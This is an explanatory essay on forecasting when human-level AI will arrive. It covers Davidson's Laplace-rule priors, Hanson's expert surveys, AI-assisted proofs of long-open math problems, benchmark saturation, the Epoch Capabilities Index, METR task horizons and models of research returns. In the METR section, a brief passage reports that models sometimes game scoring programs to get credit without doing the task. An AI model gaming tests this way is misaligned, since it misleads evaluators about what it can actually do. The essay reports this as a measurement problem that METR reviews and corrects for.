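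He starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It represents earlier beliefs by adding imaginary trials to the record:

1. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/*X*. This is equivalent to having already seen *X* imaginary years, with one "virtual success" and *X* − 1 failures.
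2. After *n* real years of failure, the record contains one success in *X* + *n* years. The chance of success next year is 1/(*X* + *n*), and the chance of failure is (*X* − 1 + *n*)/(*X* + *n*).
3. If next year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1), and so on.
4. To find the chance of *m* failures in a row, multiply these fractions. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*X* − 1 + *n*)/(*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

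In Laplace's version, *X* is 2. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The chance of no AGI by then is 65/81, or 80 percent, so the chance of AGI is 20 percent.

Davidson thinks this is far too high. With *X* = 2, the founders of the field should have given themselves a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years rises to 99 percent.

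He solves this by choosing a lower first-year chance. With *X* = 300, the chance of failure until 2036 is 363/379, which leaves a 4 percent chance of AGI.

| First-year chance | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given failure until 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

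The chance of success by 2036 simplifies to 16/(*X* + 79), so when *X* is large, the choice of *X* largely determines the result and the 64 years of failure matter little. With *X* = 300, those years lower the chance of success over 16 years only from 5 percent to 4 percent. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5 percent must have another reason to expect the work to take hundreds or thousands of years.

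Under this rule, the expected wait grows as time passes. The even-odds date is always *X* − 1 + *n* years away, so each failed year moves it two years later, a drift of 2. The conjecture curve has a drift of 1 because its even-odds date is always 117 years away.

### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. He gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is deliberately trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, his cautious estimate is a 25 percent chance within 100 years (*X* = 300). A more optimistic reading is a 50 percent chance within 50 years (*X* = 50).

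Another class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two such technologies in history, which suggests a first-year chance below 1/130. He also checks whether his method would give absurd results for other inventions. If scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected less than half of one to arrive per decade, the first-year chance for each should be below 1/100.

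The last class is the set of conjectures from AI Impacts. Their half-life of 117 years means about one in 170 open conjectures is resolved each year. Davidson considers this class the least relevant comparison, though he thinks it has the best data.

He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method well but mistakenly gives his first-year chance as 4 percent. That figure is his result for 2036, which would be 15 percent if the first-year chance were 4 percent.

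### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years as a trial. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3 percent a year, while the number of AI papers had grown by 11.4 percent a year. At these rates, a year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 percent to 8 percent.

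He also tried treating each 1 percent increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial. This gave a central estimate of 15 percent, partly because he gave half the weight to a start date close to the present, when training runs had become large enough for AGI to seem possible.

Davidson combined the methods by giving 30 percent of the initial weight to each way of counting and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent by 2036. In the most pessimistic version, he gave impossibility a weight of 20 percent. Years of failure slowly raise the probability that AGI is impossible. If *X* is 300, 64 years of failure raise it from 10 to 12 percent.

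Training compute has since grown much faster than in the lower of Davidson's two scenarios. He started from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million, and assumed that by 2036 computing would be 100 times cheaper and the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The $100 million run would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as they have recently, they will match the $100 million scenario's compute in 2026 and the $100 billion scenario's in about 2030.

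We can estimate the effect on the forecast by converting training compute into ordinary years of research. Davidson's middle assumption is that five doublings of training compute are equivalent to one doubling of total research effort. A typical field takes 16.5 years to double its total effort, so each tenfold increase in compute counts as about 11 years. On this assumption, the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok-3 provided about 28 years' worth of trials in less than five years.

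A forecaster in 2020 who learned that compute would grow this quickly should have raised their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. With *X* = 300, Davidson's lower scenario gives 7 percent and his higher one gives 13. But the trials up to Grok-3 have now failed. The remaining growth in the higher scenario, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, gives a chance of about 7 percent. If the largest runs reach the size at the end of that scenario by 2030, most of the chance that Davidson spread over 16 years will fall within the next few years.

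The number of AI researchers is harder to update, because Davidson had no direct figures for it and used the growth in papers instead. If total researcher-years have grown by 21 percent a year since 2020, the fastest rate in any of his sources, his 8 percent chance by 2036 would have been 14 percent. Faster growth in staff or computing raises the estimate by a factor of about two, less than the difference between a first-year chance of 1/1,000 and one of 1/100.

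### Objections to the method

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. He agrees that the choice is subjective, but argues that several weak comparisons can still rule out extreme values. This is a fair defense of a wide range such as 1 to 18 percent, but it gives little support to the central estimate of 8 percent.

The date of the first trial is also unclear. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. Starting the count in 5000 BC reduces the chance by 2036 to about 0.2 percent, even if the first-year chance is 1/50. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less because it saw far less technological progress than a modern one. Weighting the years by population, economic growth or technological progress turns the seven millennia before 1956 into 139 to 220 trials. With *X* = 300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3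 percent, close to the original 4 percent.

Nobody has good intuitions about a field's chance of succeeding in its first year. Davidson instead estimates the chance of success within the first 50 or 100 years and works backward to a first-year chance, so his results hardly change if a trial lasts a month instead of a year.

A more basic objection is that research doesn't work like a lottery with the same odds every year, because discoveries build on earlier ones. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success is very low at first, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their results are within a factor of two of the simple rule's, because the models contain no information about how many steps remain. He adds that his estimates can also be read directly as probabilities for the total effort AGI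 will take, without assuming that research consists of separate trials. He acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive.

His reply works for the person in isolation, who knows nothing about the remaining steps. Anyone with evidence about AI progress, such as experts' estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, should adjust the result. In 2021 Davidson thought this evidence would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as people. AI systems have improved so much since then that the same kind of evidence could now raise that chance.

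### Long-open problems solved with AI

Since 2025, AI has helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. If this continues, the conjecture study's half-life of 117 years will be a poor guide to how long problems stay open, even in mathematics.

In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method invented by Yurii Nesterov always converges on an answer, a question that had been open for 42 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, and Ryu picked out the useful parts and fed them back. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof and its correctness. One of them,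 Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation".

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several other programs checked the proof itself. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two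 years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Other claims are less certain. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Its proof came with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not match the published paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made a separate claim about the same equations. Nobody outside their team had yet checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

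OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists chosen by the company accepted the result in November, but they do not claim to understand it fully. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists have published the Lean code, but nobody has yet released the 1,147-page written proof. The result solves only the first half of the official problem.

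The Riemann, Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Institute chose in 2000. On the 117-year curve, we would expect mathematicians to solve one of the seven in 26 years. They solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, before autumn 2026. On the same curve, the chance of solving at least one of the other six in any given ten weeks is below 1 percent. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that the old rate no longer applies, even if every other claim turns out to be wrong.

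Success on obscure problems is weaker evidence, because a problem can stay open for decades without anyone working on it. Two enthusiasts thought they had used AI to produce the first solution to an Erdős problem, but Erdős himself had published one in 1977. A Google DeepMind team that examined 700 supposedly open Erdős problems in January 2026 solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

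Failures also tend to go unreported. The mathematician Terence Tao warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In May 2026, another DeepMind team did report how many problems its agent attempted. The agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars each.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. The company claimed full solutions to 63 percent of those 372, or about 6 percent of the problems it had tried. On the conjecture curve, mathematicians would need ten years to solve that share. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

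Most of these solutions still needed outside confirmation. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the figure at about a third. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions stated the original problems correctly. If only the results with Lean proofs count, the share of problems solved falls to 3 or 4 percent, which would still have taken five to seven years on the old curve.

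These results support Davidson's decision to count effort as well as years. When a company can try thousands of problems with a few hours' computing on each, how long a problem has been open is a poor guide to how much work it still needs. But the results don't show that human-level AI will arrive proportionately sooner. A computer can check a proof and reject any number of bad attempts, but no such test exists for a design for human-level AI. Even if people solved conjectures much faster, that would affect only the reference class that Davidson trusted least.

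How much AI helps may also depend on how much earlier researchers had already done. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s, so the main thing missing was effort. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

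## Measuring how far AI research has come

Davidson's outside view leaves out how much of the work researchers have already done. Hanson, who worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, tried to find out by asking them. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probability methods in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Judges rated 26.7 percent of the sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. A few colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed.

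This share is the field's fractional progress. If the pace stays constant, it gives a waiting time:

years left = years observed ÷ fraction covered − years observed

A field that covered 5 percent in 20 years needs 400 years in all, so 380 remain. At 10 percent, 180 remain.

### Two surveys, ten times apart

By 2017 Hanson had put the question to about 15 experts, mostly people he met at conferences and private events. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, most of which were between 5 and 10 percent. The lowest was under 0.5 percent, for explanations that people can understand. The highest was over 100 percent, for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a list of conditions), because programs had outdone people at it twenty years earlier.

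In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the way to human level it had come in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts both sets of answers into estimates of how many years after 2020 human-level AI will arrive.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |
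| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

Hanson suggested that experience explained the difference, since he had asked only people with twenty years in their field. The table partly supports him, although it includes only eight veterans. Their median wait is 142 years, still 230 years shorter than the 372 years in his own sample. That gap reflects a small difference in estimated progress, about 12 percent in twenty years compared with 5 percent, because a few percentage points change the wait by centuries when progress is this slow. The samples also covered different subjects. Hanson's included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as a subfield.

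Veterans may give longer waits because most of the progress was recent. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said that their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. Someone who joined in 2010 saw only the fast years. But newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. If the pace doubled every decade and a veteran correctly reported 12 percent progress in twenty years, a colleague who joined five years before the survey would have reported progress that implies a wait of about 90 years, far more than the newcomers' 24. Either the acceleration was much sharper or the newcomers were too optimistic.

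Other signs suggest that respondents had not thought very hard about their answers. Those who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years to reach human level, while those who answered for a narrow part of it implied 44, even though the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do.

### Constant pace and the wrong scale

The assumption of a constant pace matters more than the experts' estimates. The table below shows a field that covers 5 percent of the distance in its first twenty years and doubles its pace every decade.

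| Decade | Progress in that decade | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 51.7% |
| 6 | 53.3% | Over 100% |

With a doubling pace, the field would reach its goal about 39 years after the estimate, instead of 380 years at a constant pace. If the experts had said 10 percent, it would take 29 years instead of 180. A factor-of-two error about past progress changes the date by only ten years when the pace doubles.

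Steady progress can look like acceleration when measured on the wrong scale. Suppose someone invests $1 at 10 percent a year and wants $10 billion. After 217 years the account holds $1 billion, a tenth of the goal. Multiplying 217 by ten gives a total of 2,170 years, but the account reaches $10 billion after only 24 more. The logarithm of the balance is a better scale for this forecast because it grows by the same amount each year. On that scale, the investor was a tenth of the way there after 24 years, when the account held $10. Multiplying 24 by ten gives 240 years, close to the actual total of about 241.

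AI research resembles the account because its inputs grow exponentially. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson's survey, and another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. Cotra's evolution anchor, the largest of her estimates, is only about 3 × 10¹⁷ times the training compute of GPT-3. Taken literally, Hanson's extrapolation therefore implies that human-level AI needs far more computation than evolution used to produce people.

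One can avoid this conclusion by denying, as Duch did, that computing power is the main obstacle. One can also object that computing power will stop growing long before then. That is surely true, but it means the pace of the past twenty years can't be used to predict the next 372. The same objection applies to anyone who expects acceleration to continue indefinitely.

Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. He defends this wording because people looking back can easily define a field around whatever happened to succeed, which would make progress look faster than it was. This is a sensible precaution, and the 2016 survey didn't take it. It reduces bias in the reported fractions, but it doesn't show that they grow in a straight line.

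### Hanson's subfields in 2026

Enough time has passed to test the straight-line projection in a few subfields. Melanie Mitchell told Hanson in 2012 that analogical reasoning had come 5 percent of the way in twenty years. At that pace it would have reached 8.5 percent by 2026. The nearest modern tests are abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates that the best models have probably passed the average person on such puzzles but not the experts. The estimate is shaky, since four of the ten runs of its statistical model put AI below the average person. Even so, 8.5 percent looks much too low, unless these puzzles measure very little of what Mitchell meant by analogical reasoning.

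Aaron Dollar said in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1 percent of the way, although he had noticed progress speeding up. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 64.9 percent on tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6 percent.

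Neither result shows human-level grasping, because a production line is far more orderly than a kitchen and a simulated robot never has to handle a slippery cup. But if progress were linear, the field would have advanced by about half a percentage point since 2014, and it has clearly advanced more than that.

In language, Claire Cardie put progress at 20 percent in 2013, and Henry Kautz put it at 10 percent in 2016, though he noticed that it was accelerating. Nine years after Kautz's estimate, GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing test. Several of the other subfields, such as computer-assisted training, have no obvious test.

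### Benchmarks and their ceilings

Most measurements of AI progress now come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored in a standard way. A benchmark score is more objective than an expert's guess, but each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that if all the questions are about equally hard, the score changes quickly while models are near that level and hardly at all before or after. If the difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wider range, but the results are noisy because there are only a few questions at each level.

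As models improve, their scores bunch together near the top and the benchmark stops distinguishing between them. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI finds that it tends to happen within one to three years. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 language benchmarks. They took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth best's, and compared it with the standard error, the size of gap that chance alone might produce:

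saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the five models are level and falls toward 0 as they separate. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were already saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four benchmarks had secret questions.

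The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top model scores 90 percent on 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 88 percent, their method gives an index of 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. Using the full 1,000 would give 0.13, which they class as low. When they tried the full number on their data, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks remained in the same class.

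Saturation also has no fixed relation to human ability. Models can exceed the human score on a test and still score differently from one another. They can also all get stuck at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, until someone finds a better method.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because individual benchmarks quickly stop being useful, Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models that have taken different sets of tests can be compared if the sets overlap. For example, if one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test make it possible to place both models and all three tests on the same scale.

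*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above should score 88 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

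The formula fits equally well if one adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale, so someone has to fix two points by hand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10 percent more capable than one that scores 150, just as 22 degrees Celsius is not 10 percent hotter than 20.

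The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90 percent faster slightly earlier, in April 2024. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 166.

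A single number hides differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. At the recent pace, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes its difficulty estimates for them as probably too high, because so few models have done well on them yet.

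### METR's task horizon

METR's task horizon uses a unit that people understand, the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it, and METR now calculates it from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
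2. An AI model attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The computer finds the *h* and β that best match the results.
4. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

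The value of β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its results imply a β of roughly 0.6, which puts the 80 percent horizon at only about 1.2 hours. The same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at around 20 seconds, though METR doesn't report one because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it. So despite the headline figure of twelve hours, nobody could leave the model alone with twelve hours of important work.

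A model's chance of success varies among tasks as long as its time horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it has since grown faster. It rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI found a smaller speedup, with growth becoming 40 percent faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling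 time to five months.

### What can distort the horizon

The most serious problem is a shortage of long tasks. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and the best models now succeed at most of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near this limit, a handful of tasks can change the result by hours. Leaving out the tasks METR has published, about 15 percent of the total, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did well on five of them, all long machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the published tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

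The curve can also give a model a shorter horizon for performing better. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it did not, its 50 percent horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. This is because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at longer tasks. METR therefore compared several other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50 percent horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

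The task lengths are rough. Experts estimated 29 percent of them because METR had no valid times for people doing those tasks, and about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated their lengths. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

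Models can also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, which gets them credit for tasks they can't do. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss makes the measured horizon too long.

These errors affect the horizon itself much more than its growth rate. METR's confidence intervals usually extend about a factor of two in either direction. If the figure for Opus 4.6 is wrong by that much, the doubling time since GPT-4 is still between 4.1 and 5.4 months.

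But a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of a task's length. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises steeply, among tasks that take weeks.

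### Speed and distance

Measuring the distance to human-level AI requires an endpoint and a unit that keeps the same meaning throughout. Hanson's question defines human level as 100 percent, but nobody knows how much progress one percent represents. ECI and the task horizon have better units but no endpoint. They are good evidence that AI has improved faster since 2024, but they can't be used by themselves to measure how much further it has to go.

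If the task horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, AI would succeed half the time at well-specified software tasks that take a working month of 167 hours by the middle of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, that would happen by spring 2028. Both dates assume 3.8 doublings from a horizon of 12 hours. METR compares the professionals it timed to new employees or freelancers, because they lack the background knowledge that experienced staff have. It expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude, and it found that AI does worse on messier tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 analysis of METR's results, adds that a program could score every task in the original set, and that current training methods work best on tasks of this kind.

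The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give ECI an endpoint by adding people to the scale, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale did not fit both people and AI, because people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while the reverse is true for many models. On four separate scales, how AI compares with people depends on the skill. AI has probably passed every human group on science questions, though these mostly test broad recall. On long practical tasks it was about level with a skilled generalist in August 2026, and on abstract puzzles it would catch up with experts in spring 2027 if the trend continued. But the Policy Lab had scores for only 6 percent of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and only a handful of measurements of people on the practical tasks.

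A more direct way to measure the distance is to give AI real work and judge the results as if an employee had produced them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models this way on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

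## Why research progress could speed up or slow down

The past pace of AI research is a good guide to its future pace only if the amount of work and the progress made per year of work both stay the same, and neither is likely to. Laboratories are quickly hiring people and buying computers, while the easiest discoveries are getting used up. Forecasting the pace requires knowing how people, computers and earlier discoveries combine to produce new discoveries. Moravec and Hanson argued about this in March 1998.

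### Moravec's thousand researchers

In Moravec's staffing model, 1,000 researchers who start with 100 MIPS each reach the 100 million MIPS needed for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total computing budget reach it in year 14. Each researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does each workstation with its upkeep, so the full field spends $200 million a year. The cost of computing halves every year, so doubling the computing budget per researcher saves a year. Cutting the field to 500 researchers without reducing the total computing budget therefore brings the date forward to year 19, and cutting it to 125 brings it to year 17.

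Moravec leaves out the salaries saved by dismissing people. Dismissing 500 people frees $100 million a year, which is enough to triple, rather than double, the computing power available to each person who remains. But because salaries were only half the original budget, counting the savings can never bring the date forward by more than a year.

Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the opposite assumption, that extra workers never get in each other's way, is just as implausible, because the best plan would then be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. He asked for a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs, to find the best plan between these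 extremes.

### A production function for research

A forecast first has to combine people and machines into a single quantity, research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) weights each input by its share of spending. If a laboratory divides its budget well, increasing an input by 1 percent should raise research effort by 1 percent times that share. In Moravec's model, researchers and computing power have equal shares. If the same rule holds for large changes, research effort is then proportional to the square root of the product of the number of researchers and their total computing power.

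| Researchers kept | Moravec's date | Date with salaries counted | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Year 20 | Year 20 | 100% |
| 500 | Year 19 | Year 18.4 | 87% |
| 125 | Year 17 | Year 16.1 | 48% |
| 10 | Year 14 (rounded up from 13.4) | Year 12.4 | 14% |

Under these assumptions, which Moravec was right to doubt, dismissing half the researchers would slow research only a little, but if only ten remained, they would work at a seventh of the original rate.

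The next step is to turn effort into progress. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula that most recent models of AI research have adapted:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

*A* is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency. *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *a* describes how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Hanson's plan to hire millions of researchers on the last day would work only if *a* were 1.

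The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *b* is 0.5, every doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29 percent unless research effort increases. To keep the growth rate constant, research effort has to double *b*/*a* times for each doubling of the technology. The inverse, *a*/*b*, is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research doubles.

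### How quickly ideas become harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020) calculated that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a return of roughly five density doublings per doubling of research effort.

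Each doubling of research effort still produced five doublings of transistor density, although people often cite the 18-fold increase in effort as a sign that research is running out of ideas. Progress would have slowed if the number of researchers had stopped growing. If the amount of research had instead doubled with every doubling of density, progress would have accelerated enormously.

The returns to research are much less certain for AI software. If growth rates are steady, the returns can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which gives returns of 1. They base the figure for effort on the growth in laboratories' staff (two- to threefold a year) and in AI chips (about 3.3-fold a year).

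The calculated returns to effort depend on which estimate of efficiency growth one accepts. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, the returns are only 0.37 (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3). If it grows 10-fold, as Epoch AI guesses, they are 2.1. Effort may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort did grow faster, the same progress took more of it, so the returns are lower than these figures.

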